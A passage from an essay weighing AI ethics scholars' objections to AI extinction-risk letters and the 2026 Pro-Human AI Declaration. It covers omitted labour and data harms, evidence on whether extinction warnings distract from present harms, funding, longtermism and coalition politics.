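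| Disclosure of training data and model design | Nothing so specific; AI must be "transparent" |
| A say for the people most affected | "Democratic support" for decisions about AI's role in work and society |

On power and accountability *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* goes further than the DAIR authors did. They asked for companies to be accountable for their systems' outputs, and the declaration's endorsers want executives to face criminal penalties if their systems cause catastrophic harm. The principle that AI must not act as a "liability shield" is close to DAIR's insistence that responsibility lies with the builders. The public seems to agree. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) surveyed 1,004 likely American voters and found that 72 per cent wanted AI companies to bear legal responsibility for harms. (The Institute wrote the questions, and also the principles it was testing.)

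The principle on data rights does not cover artists' work. It gives people "power over their personal data", with rights to see, correct and delete it, even from training sets. Personal data is information about a person, such as her address or medical history, so a novelist could use the principle to remove her biography from a training set, but not her novels. The right of deletion also applies only after a company has taken the data, so it doesn't require the company to get consent first, and it includes no payment.

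Data workers might appeal to the principle of "Shared Prosperity", but hoping that AI's benefits spread widely does not commit anyone to paying a set wage or limiting how much abusive material a person must read in a day. The preamble comes closest to naming creative workers when it warns of humans "replaced as creators, counselors, caregivers and companions". It presents them as people who will lose work to AI, but does not mention that companies used their work to build it.

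The declaration also contains no principle on discrimination, which several of the scholars became known for studying. In 2023 Bloomberg analysed more than 5,000 pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion and found that those of high-paying jobs mostly showed lighter-skinned people. Labelling such pictures as machine-made would not help much, because they would still be biased. The declaration has no principle on AI's electricity use, water use or emissions either.

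Marshall Herskovitz, a screenwriter who co-wrote *The Last Samurai*, complained that the declaration does not protect the dignity of labour. The text supports his complaint. The declaration calls for AI to "enhance human dignity" in general, but no principle mentions wages, working conditions or the right to join a union. Work appears in the principle on democratic authority, as one of several things that AI might transform. A screenwriter would notice this, because Hollywood's writers and actors struck in 2023 partly over AI. The actors' contract that followed requires studios to get an actor's consent, and to pay, before they use a digital copy of the actor. So at least one of the endorsing unions had already won a consent clause from employers.

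Catholic leaders have been more explicit about work. The US Conference of Catholic Bishops includes "Promote the Dignity of Work" in its ten-point list for keeping AI "at the service of humanity". Kochan, in *Heeding the pope's call to ensure AI protects human dignity*, welcomes Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, because it calls on employers to respect workers' right to a voice in shaping the future of work. That is closer to what the DAIR authors wanted for labellers and gig workers than anything in the declaration, although a right to a voice is not a right to better pay.

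Newton-Rex, who organised the creators' statement in 2024, endorsed the Pro-Human declaration even though it has no clause on training with consent, presumably because he thought the rest was worth supporting. His endorsement shows that a person can care a great deal about an omitted harm and still sign, which is a reasonable answer to scholars who refuse to sign because of an omission.

### "We Must Act Now"

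In July 2026 economists published a short statement that at first appears to deal with labour. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford organised it with Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham, and more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed it, including sixteen Nobel laureates (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). They warned that AI may become "radically more powerful" within ten years and transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They wanted economists, policymakers and technology leaders to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer AI to complement humans.

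The only risk they named was "large-scale job displacement". Displacement is a serious problem, and may prove far larger than the exploitation of data workers if AI replaces workers as quickly as the signatories fear. But a remedy for displacement will not necessarily help the people AI companies exploit. Someone who loses an office job to AI may need unemployment pay or retraining, while a data labeller in Nairobi needs better pay, psychological care and protection from dismissal for joining a union.

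However, the two problems could make each other worse. If AI displaces large numbers of office workers, more people will compete for jobs training AI, and contractors will be able to offer lower pay. Economists would be well placed to study this, and their statement doesn't rule it out, since displacement was only one example of a risk. Agrawal also warned in the press release that AI might "severely" concentrate wealth, which is close to DAIR's complaint about power.

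The signatories did not say what should be built or what it should do. According to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026), the organisers won broad agreement, with nearly 2,000 signatories after two days, by keeping the statement "tight and vague". The economist John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution mocked it, objecting that policymakers were supposed to act "before they have any idea what they're doing", and was glad that nobody had steered the development of the steam engine. The vagueness therefore didn't protect the signatories from opponents of regulation, and it left data workers with no commitments to hold anyone to.

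One signatory, Daron Acemoglu of MIT, wrote more pointedly on X that the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do whatever a person can) was "in all but name, an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work". Acemoglu also signed the pause letter and endorsed the Pro-Human declaration. In 2026 he was still concerned that AI would take people's work away. Korinek, one of the organisers, was on leave from the University of Virginia to work at Anthropic. He may well have reached his views independently, but the DAIR authors had this kind of position in mind when they wrote about academics who depend on Silicon Valley.

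### Why the gap persists

Length explains fairly well why the 2023 letters left out labour and data exploitation. A one-sentence statement on extinction has no room for the grievances of labellers and illustrators. The pause letter was only a couple of pages long, and an omission from so short a text proves little. The DAIR authors' reply, which was about as long, does not mention AI's environmental impact. They had argued at length in 2021 that this impact mattered, and nobody would conclude from the omission that they had stopped caring about it.

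The pause letter had room for a list of longer-term policies, so it could have added, in about ten words, that companies should ask before using people's work. By 2026 length was no excuse. The Pro-Human declaration gives two separate principles to the welfare of children, and the bishops covered both work and the care of creation under ten headings. An AI code for developers on the website of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications covers "personal data and intellectual property" in the last of its eleven points. The declaration has three times as many points and includes personal data but not intellectual property.

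A broad coalition may also have avoided subjects on which its members disagreed. The Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026) describes a meeting of about 90 people in a New Orleans hotel, where church leaders and conservative academics sat beside union representatives. That group would have struggled to agree on a clause about carbon emissions, and perhaps on one about the wages of foreign contractors.

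The same explanation works badly for creative work. In July 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to let people sue AI companies that train on their copyrighted work or personal data without consent, so a coalition of actors and evangelicals could presumably have agreed on the issue too. The drafters also kept several clauses that were bound to cause arguments, such as the ban on developing superintelligence. They asked signatories only to agree with "the spirit" of the principles, and the Project Liberty Institute endorsed the text while noting that some provisions on liability and competition still needed work. People who disliked a clause on artists' pay could have done the same. The Institute's summary of its poll includes no question on data workers or payment for creative work, so nothing suggests that the drafters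 left these out because voters disliked them.

The organisers more likely left out labour and data exploitation because they have a different idea of what is wrong with AI. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, called the pro-human movement an "immune response" to a "reckless race-to-replace humans", according to Hardin. Max Tegmark, its chair, told reporters that superintelligence "by definition, can replace every human job", according to Dawn. For someone who believes this, a data labeller's pay is a small and temporary problem, because the labeller will lose the job along with everyone else.

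This view fits what the letters include and leave out. Propaganda, job losses, addictive chatbots, monopolies and runaway systems, which the letters include, may happen once a company has built an AI system and people use it. The letters leave out underpaid labelling, unlicensed books and heavy electricity use, which are part of how companies build the system. The exception is personal data in training sets, which the letters do mention. The DAIR authors start with how companies build AI because they think it shows what kind of business it is, while people who fear superintelligence start with what the machine will be able to do.

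The American unions shared the organisers' priority, at least in public. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) reported that at an event in April 2026, Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers wanted a human being to be "in charge of society — not a robot and not a chatbot". Sean O'Brien, the president of the Teamsters, has called for a safety driver in every robotaxi. Union leaders speak for their own members, who are mostly afraid of losing their jobs. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute's parent federation does have a link to data workers, because one of its member unions has organised people who rate answers for Google. But none of the supporting organisations that Hardin names represents the labellers in Kenya or the Philippines, so probably nobody in New Orleans was there to speak for them.

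A letter about extinction can defensibly put the danger of replacement first, because it only has to describe one danger. That order is harder to defend in a declaration of how AI should "serve humanity", since the people who label its training data are part of humanity too. The drafters did not have to choose between the two camps, because some clauses would have suited both. If companies had to disclose their training data, as the DAIR authors asked in 2023, novelists could find out whether a company had used their books, and safety inspectors could check whether a model's training data included material on making weapons.

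## The claim that extinction warnings crowd out present harms

Several AI ethics scholars claim that letters about extinction make people such as data workers worse off, rather than merely failing to help them, because public attention is limited and the signatories use it up on a danger that may never arrive. If so, a scholar who studies wrongful arrests has a reason not to sign even a letter she believes to be true.

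Mitchell told Reuters in March 2023 that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". After the extinction statement, Vice quoted Raji asking why something should "need to be framed as an 'existential risk' in order to matter". She was puzzled that people preferred a story about saving the world over helping the next person.

Others worried that the warnings would distract regulators. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, said the pause letter "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now", according to the institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause on training*. Dylan Baker, a research engineer at DAIR, told Popular Science that talk of hypothetical risks distracted both regulators and the public. Bender thought the companies were distracting people on purpose. The Columbia Journalism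 Review quoted her tweet that "AI bros" shout "Look a monster!" to distract everyone from what they are doing.

Dan Hendrycks, who organised the extinction statement, replied on Twitter that society can manage several risks at once. He thought it would be reckless to attend only to present harms and equally reckless to ignore them. CNN (2023) reported that he also named systemic bias, misinformation and cyberattacks among the risks "that need to be addressed".

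The scholars accept that a government can pass laws on both extinction risk and present harms, but they doubt that it will. An essay in Noema argued that institutions have finite attention and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it, so when several hundred eminent people warn of extinction, others will focus on it too. But attention to one problem can also spread to related ones. After a plane crash, editors run stories about minor aviation faults that they would have ignored a week earlier, and they make room by cutting coverage of unrelated topics such as farming or football.

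*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* concedes that a warning could distract people if it is very abstract, concerns only future systems and explicitly plays down current harms. The extinction statement is abstract, but its organisers did not play down current harms, and their preamble mentions "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks". This test may be too lenient, though, because people can forget a problem when nobody mentions it.

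### What the public worries about

Two political scientists at the University of Zurich tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They ran the first experiment in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. They balanced each sample for ideology and gender, and nobody took part twice.

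One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Another read five about AI's immediate dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent across topics.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked to what extent AI was likely to cause each problem or capable of causing it. They suspected that people were mixing up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so they asked about these separately in the second experiment. In the third, they asked all the questions again.

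The table gives the effect of the existential headlines in points on the rating scale. The adjusted P value is roughly the probability of an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference, corrected for the number of hypotheses, of which Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 in advance. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
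|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
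| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

People who read about catastrophe became more likely to think that AI could cause one. They did not become reliably less worried about present harms, and in the first experiment they became slightly more worried. In the third experiment, participants still thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

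Only the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment supports the critics. Participants who had just read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, perhaps because biased hiring looks small beside the end of humanity. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third experiment did not replicate it. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the true effect in the third experiment was between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. A small distraction effect is therefore possible, but one as large as 0.42 points is unlikely.

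Participants saw five headlines in one sitting, which is little exposure compared with months of news. The rating scales may also have been too crude. Participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate ones, which is hard to understand if they were picturing everyone's death. They could also give every risk a ten, so the ratings did not make them choose between risks. Hoes and Gilardi did ask people to rank risks in the first two experiments, which is closer to making them choose, but they tested the distraction claim on the ratings.

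Their title is bolder than their conclusion that they found no "consistent evidence" of systematic distraction. Hoes was careful to say in the University of Zurich's press release that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who fear extinction from AI, says less carefully that the claim of distraction "simply is not true".

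*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, gives a fairer reading. It treats the experiments as evidence against a simple version of the claim about individuals, but leaves open the questions of funding, regulatory attention and agenda-setting. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential AI governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. So far the only replication seems to be Hoes and Gilardi's own third experiment.

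Extinction warnings may leave other worries intact because they do not grip most people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and policy organisations, argue that such warnings have not led to lasting public action because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and cannot see themselves in the story. Concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. Signatories who want public support therefore seem to have a practical reason to discuss present harms. But the paper came out ten months before Jacob Coxon's resignation, so neither it nor the Zurich experiments can show the effect of a warning as widely reported as his.

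### What journalists write about

In June 2023 Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that "doomsday talk" was dominating debates about AI and letting a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. A month earlier CNN's media newsletter had made nearly the opposite complaint, that newsrooms had treated the extinction statement as "just another headline". It noted that some major news organisations had not put the statement on their homepages.

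Counting articles gives a better idea than either impression. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language news published between January 2022 and October 2024 and used a language model to identify and sort the harms described. Their final set had 16,312 articles from 27 countries, and an article could fall into more than one category.

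| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses, deception and election interference | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy, discrimination and copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Privacy and discrimination each appeared in about 13 per cent of articles, nearly twice as many as existential risk. Right-leaning outlets covered extinction somewhat more than left-leaning ones (9.1 per cent against 6.8) and hardly mentioned the environment. So extinction did not dominate the news, but journalists wrote about it roughly four times as often as about AI's environmental damage, one of the main subjects of the Stochastic Parrots paper.

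The count is incomplete because paywalls and dead links kept the researchers from collecting almost three quarters of the articles they sought. The model also classified some harms too poorly for the results to be usable, including the concentration of power, which is a major concern of the DAIR authors. The researchers did not compare coverage before and after the letters, as a proper test of the claim would require.

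*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares 5,846 articles from the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The later period includes the pause letter and ends about when the extinction statement appeared. In that period, journalists used more of the language of warning and more often mentioned "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without saying what they were. This gives the critics some support, because such vague warnings don't inform readers about present harms such as wrongful arrests. But ChatGPT itself may have caused the change, and the journalists were not necessarily referring to extinction when they mentioned unspecified dangers.

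Journalists seem to share the scholars' priorities more than many researchers do. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared news from six countries with academic papers on AI risk and found that journalists gave more weight to tangible harms such as misinformation and economic damage.

Positive coverage of AI may crowd out present harms more than extinction warnings do. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues, which found that coverage was mostly positive and had an economic slant. A later study of the New York Times and two newspapers in the Netherlands and Brazil found more critical reporting. But journalists still kept returning to the idea that the technology was inevitable, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*.

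### What legislators do with their time

Even a perfect survey experiment could not show whether extinction warnings take up legislators' time. A participant can rate extinction as a serious concern without rating bias any lower, but a Senate leader who spends a morning on extinction has less time for bias. He also relies on company chiefs, advisers and professors who sign letters to judge what is urgent, and the experiments did not set out to study these people. Public concern about bias could therefore stay as high as Hoes and Gilardi found it even if the Senate stopped scheduling time for the issue.

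Bender and Hanna gave an example from that calendar on their podcast in May 2026. After they played a clip of Bernie Sanders saying that the Senate had held "no serious discussions" about the existential threat, Bender objected that one of the nine AI Insight Forums, a series of private meetings between senators and invited experts, was "entirely dedicated to this topic".

They were right that the forum on long-term risks took place, although it was the eighth. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) welcomed participants on 6 December 2023 to the "eighth and penultimate" forum, which covered "preventing doomsday scenarios". He also recalled the pause letter, so its signatories had evidently caught his attention. The ninth forum, held that afternoon, was about national security.

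"Entirely dedicated" is a slight exaggeration. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists seventeen participants, including Bengio and Russell, but also Janet Haven, who heads the research institute Data & Society, and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO Technology Institute. They discussed deepfakes and argued about whether long-term or short-term risks deserved priority. Okezue Bell, president of the non-profit Fidutam, told Miller that many thought dealing with near-term concerns would help prevent long-term ones. Schumer's closing statement mentioned "both immediate and long-term risks".

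The forum was also a small part of the series. It lasted two hours, and only two senators joined the four hosts. Five joined them for the forum on national security, and eleven came to at least one of the two November forums on elections and on privacy and liability. Another forum covered copyright and transparency. Companies supplied 44 of the 108 participants in the first six forums, so legislators heard more from industry than from people who fear extinction.

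One detail does favour the critics. When Schumer announced his plan in June 2023, he listed copyright and transparency as separate topics. They were later combined into one forum, while doomsday scenarios still had a forum devoted almost entirely to them. Schumer may have had other reasons for combining the two topics, but this is the closest the series comes to showing that present harms lost time while extinction did not.

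Congress did not then pass a law on extinction risk. In May 2024 the four hosts published a roadmap that asked for at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defence. One of the few federal laws on AI harms since the letters, the Take It Down Act of 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Bender and Hanna named this harm in 2023 as one of those more deserving of attention.

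People who warn of extinction are also dissatisfied with the policy agenda. In *The current bottleneck is political will*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the head of a think tank who expects a catastrophe within a few years complained that policymakers "are still worried about the wrong risks". He would presumably not have said this if extinction had taken over the agenda.

The Biden White House addressed both kinds of risk. In the summer of 2023 AI companies made voluntary commitments to the president, which Bender and Hanna dismissed in Scientific American as "toothless" and as hinting at an apocalypse instead of emphasising real threats. That October, however, Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government and also covered discrimination, privacy, fraud and job losses. President Trump revoked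 the order in January 2025.

California is a more direct test, because its legislature passed bills of both kinds in the same year. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes caused by the largest models. The same month he signed a law requiring developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data, which is close to what the DAIR authors had asked for. A separate bill against discrimination by automated systems failed that year, and nobody has shown whether SB 1047 took time or goodwill that the discrimination bill needed.

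The British government is a better example for the critics. The question of extinction had reached, in the words of *Big bang, low bar*, "tables in the White House and 10 Downing Street" before the government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three of the four discussions of risk there covered misuse, unexpected advances and loss of control, while the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers argued that countries could deal with such harms through their own laws and existing international processes, which is reasonable only if those processes work.

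The American vice-president, Kamala Harris, used the occasion to make Raji's point in a speech in London. She described an old man who loses his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm, and asked, "is that not existential for him?" Her speech suggests that a summit about extinction can also draw attention to present harms, at least when someone powerful insists on it.

The government also launched an AI Safety Institute at the summit. In February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Officials with a limited staff chose to focus on the most severe dangers and explicitly excluded bias, a present harm. But the institute still covers other present harms, including fraud and child sexual abuse, in its work on criminal misuse. Fear of extinction may not have been the only motive. President Trump, who had taken office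 the month before, was hostile to work on bias, and Britain wanted good relations with him.

### Where the money goes

Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, wrote in October 2023 that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) makes the related argument that longtermism and effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited money, "receive outsized resources" because their ideas suit Silicon Valley.

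Money for one cause is not necessarily taken from another. A donor who pays for research on runaway AI might otherwise have given to malaria prevention, or not given at all. To show diversion, critics would need to find funders who cut their support for work on present harms after the letters, but grants made in the first few months suggest the opposite. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years, after giving it $1 million over three years in 2021. It also gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, a much higher annual rate than before. In November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for AI work in the public interest.

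These grants are weak evidence about the long run, because foundations often decide many months ahead and all kinds of funders were putting money into AI. They are also weak evidence about political influence. On Bender and Hanna's podcast, Nathalie Maréchal said that effective altruists were pouring money into congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks. If she is right, extinction warnings could take up more of legislators' time even if no ethics organisation lost a grant, because more of the people briefing legislators would be people who fear extinction.

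## The objection to sponsors and fellow signatories, and why some critics signed

Some scholars distrusted the pause letter because of its publisher, an objection that no rewording could have removed. In its March 2023 reply, DAIR wrote that the risks the letter's signatories feared were the focus of "a dangerous ideology" called longtermism. Three years later, a similar distrust extended to fellow signatories when Steve Bannon endorsed the Pro-Human declaration.

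### Longtermism and the Future of Life Institute

Longtermists believe that a person's life matters just as much if she lives in the future. Since humanity may last a very long time, they conclude that most of the people whose lives we can affect have not been born yet. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that the part of the universe humans could reach might support 10⁵⁸ lives, counting people simulated on computers.

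Numbers this large can outweigh every other consideration. If a research project reduced the chance of extinction by one in a trillion, then on Bostrom's figure it would save an average of 10⁵⁸ × 10⁻¹² = 10⁴⁶ lives. A programme that was certain to save everybody alive today would save about 8 × 10⁹. Someone who accepted the arithmetic would fund the research first. Many longtermists distrust such calculations, but their critics still consider the reasoning dangerous. On Bender and Hanna's podcast, Nathalie Maréchal complained that effective altruists claim to represent billions of people who have never been born. Bender called 10⁵⁸ a "very specific, very ridiculous number".

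Critics also blame longtermists for the AI race that now frightens them. Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies ideas about human extinction, said in Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* that longtermists had presented artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a "messianic thing", that billionaires believed them and companies began to build it, "and then suddenly they're freaking out". There is some truth in this. Altman wrote in February 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known person warning of AI doom, had helped DeepMind get funding.

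The Future of Life Institute has ties to this circle. Bostrom and Musk both appeared on its early list of advisers, and Musk wrote in 2022 that a book on longtermism by the philosopher William MacAskill was "a close match for my philosophy". Mitchell drew the conclusion that most scholars cared about, which was that the pause letter promoted "a set of priorities and a narrative on AI" that suited the Institute's supporters, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

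But people can fear AI without being longtermists. A 1 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone would mean an expected 80 million deaths among people alive now, roughly the toll of the Second World War. The link to longtermism may explain why the Institute chose its subject, but it is not evidence that the danger is unreal.

### The TESCREAL bundle

In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, Gebru and Torres argued that longtermism belongs to a bundle of seven overlapping ideologies, which they gave the acronym TESCREAL.

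| Ideology | Main idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing |
| Extropianism | A Californian form of transhumanism that expected progress without limit |
| Singularitarianism | Machines will soon surpass human intelligence, and people should help this to go well |
| Cosmism (the modern kind) | Humans will merge with machines and spread through space |
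| Rationalism | An online community that tries to reason better, many of whose members fear AI |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence to do the most good with limited money |
| Longtermism | Influencing the far future is a key moral priority of our time |

Gebru and Torres trace the bundle to eugenics, the movement that hoped to improve humanity by controlling who had children. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society in 1959. Gebru and Torres think the eugenicists' contempt for people they considered inferior persists among those who want to build AGI. Here critics often mention Bostrom, who apologised in January 2023 for a 1996 email claiming that Black people were less intelligent than white people.

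An idea's origins are weak evidence against it. Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher, who built much of modern statistics, were eugenicists too, and researchers who measure bias in AI systems use their methods. One man's ugly email is also weak evidence about the thousands of people who have since given money to effective altruist charities.

The paper's engineering argument is stronger and gets less attention. An engineer can test a bridge or a translation program because she knows what it is for and the conditions it has to work in. Gebru and Torres conclude that a system meant to do everything for everyone can't be properly tested for safety, because its purpose and operating conditions can't be specified. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead. Signatories of the superintelligence statement wanted something surprisingly similar in October 2025, though they were worried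 that someone might succeed in building superintelligence, whereas Gebru and Torres object that AGI can't be defined.

Maréchal (2026), in *Tech Policy Is on the Front Line of Fascism vs. Democracy*, uses the TESCREAL bundle to explain American politics. She writes that its believers regard privacy, anti-discrimination law and even democracy as "speed bumps" on the way to a godlike machine. She adds that news outlets have described the 2026 primaries as a contest between two TESCREAL camps, one allied with Trump and in favour of speed, the other worried about existential risk.

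That last observation makes the bundle less useful as a guide to policy, though it still indicates what people imagine. If two of its camps are spending money to defeat each other, a legislator who learns that a lobbyist belongs to the bundle still doesn't know whether the lobbyist wants to accelerate AI or stop it.

The Pro-Human declaration doesn't fit the label neatly either. Its drafters complained in the preamble of an "influential fringe" that advocates "altering or replacing humanity itself", which is a fair description of the more extreme transhumanists. But they also included a principle against irreversibly limiting humanity's future options, a worry that longtermists have written about at length. One of the endorsing organisations, Globaïa, publishes *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which credits Gebru and Torres with identifying the seven ideologies. So at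 least one endorser knew the critique well and endorsed a text that the Future of Life Institute had helped to produce.

### The Institute's money

The Musk Foundation gave the Institute €3,531,696 ($4,177,996) in 2021, according to PC Gamer, which called the foundation the Institute's largest listed donor. Musk had already promised the Institute $10 million for AI safety research in 2015.

But the list of donors cannot have been complete. Politico reported in March 2024 that Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had given the Institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021, roughly 160 times the Musk Foundation's donation. The Institute had therefore stopped depending on Musk well before it published the pause letter, and has since had enough money to run campaigns that most ethics organisations could not afford.

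Musk's interests still gave the scholars good grounds for suspicion. He had co-founded OpenAI and left on bad terms in 2018, and a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have held the company back. Business records later showed that he had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, in Nevada on 9 March 2023, less than two weeks before the date on the letter. Readers who saw his name near the top of the list did not know this. None of this shows that he wrote the letter or paid for it, and the Institute says its own staff wrote it.

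The Institute has since moved away from the industry. Its 2017 conference at Asilomar in California produced 23 principles for AI research, which Altman, Musk and Hassabis all endorsed. Nobody from the industry was invited to the New Orleans meeting behind the Pro-Human declaration. Emilia Javorsky of the Institute called this "a very deliberate design choice" in Tina Nguyen's account of the meeting, which the Institute for Family Studies republished. She had noticed at other events that corporate interests eventually dominated the room because of their size and money.

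The same reasoning applies to the Institute, which is a large funder among much smaller groups. According to Dawn, in March 2026 it was also running an $8 million advertising campaign, "Protect What's Human", aimed at voters in five American states. The declaration's web page invites readers to join the campaign's mailing list. A small non-profit that endorses the text therefore lends its name to a campaign it has no say in, and scholars who accept the principles might reasonably object to this.

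### Standing beside Steve Bannon

Bannon ran the right-wing news site Breitbart, served as chief strategist to President Trump and now hosts the *War Room* podcast. He signed the superintelligence statement in October 2025, but that list grew to more than a hundred thousand names. He is more prominent on the page of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which lists him second among the individual endorsers, between Bengio and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser.

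Some people on the left found this unacceptable. According to second-hand accounts, the technologist Anil Dash refused to sign alongside Bannon, and the researcher Tan Zhi-Xuan did not want to sign either. Neither is an AI ethics scholar in the sense that the eleven are. Dash is an entrepreneur and writer, and Tan works on aligning AI systems with human values, which is closer to the safety side of the dispute.

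Maréchal, a technology policy researcher who has worked on digital rights for years, comes closer. On the podcast, she warned against the "enemy of my enemy is my friend fallacy", though she was talking about Bernie Sanders and his new sympathy for people who fear extinction, not about the declaration. Sanders knows that the technology industry behaves badly, she said, and effective altruists are quarrelling with the industry's right wing, so progressives conclude that effective altruists must be their friends. She thought the effective altruists' money made this easier to believe.

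Both her hosts are among the eleven. They played a clip in which Max Tegmark described what he jokingly called "the Bernie to Bannon coalition", and Hanna responded with "endless screaming". Neither Hanna nor Bender named the declaration, although Hanna's remark that effective altruism is "pro-human, don't you know?" sounds like a dig at it.

Maréchal had heard progressive non-profits in Washington reply that they wanted to work with people who fear extinction and persuade them to care about discrimination and poverty too, since the same policies would help with both. She said this was impossible because the extinction risk "is made up". But a law can solve a real problem even if some of its supporters voted for it because of an imaginary one. For example, the declaration's endorsers want companies to test chatbots before release for signs that they increase suicidal thoughts, and such tests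 would protect lonely teenagers whatever the senators who required them believed about superintelligence.

Maréchal is more convincing when she writes about who would carry out the laws, using age checks as her example. Parents want to keep children away from harmful services, so legislators propose that websites verify users' ages, which in practice means collecting an identity document or a face scan. Without strong privacy law, companies can sell the data to brokers, and government agencies can buy from a broker what they would otherwise need a subpoena to obtain. Maréchal could imagine a useful debate about age checks in a country whose government respected people's rights, but she does not think the United States is such a country at present.

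Spitfire News described the problem at a town hall in New York in March 2026. Humans First, the organiser, is a new advocacy group that has endorsed the declaration, and its staff include both left-wing organisers and Joe Allen, a former *War Room* correspondent. Almost everyone raised a hand when asked whether mass surveillance worried them. The group was also supporting a Florida bill to stop children from opening accounts with companion chatbots without a parent's permission, which would probably require age checks. The reporter observed that Democrats often supply the votes such bills need, but that Trump's administration or officials like Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, would enforce them.

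Some conservatives also feel that the alliance is using them. *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an article in the partisan right-wing newsletter The Dossier, accuses effective altruists of using Allen to infiltrate the right, though it is poor evidence of what they intended. An organiser told Spitfire News that the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement, originally incubated Humans First, which is now independent.

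### The case for signing

People who sign a letter agree to its text. If Bannon thinks that companies should not exploit lonely children, that is no reason for anyone else to stop thinking so. Allen compared the coalition's concerns to poison in the water supply, which most people oppose whatever their party. Someone who refuses to join any list that includes a person she despises also lets him keep her from supporting a good cause just by signing first. On an open list, someone else can add his name, as a prankster presumably did in 2023 when the pause letter briefly listed Xi Jinping, the president of China.

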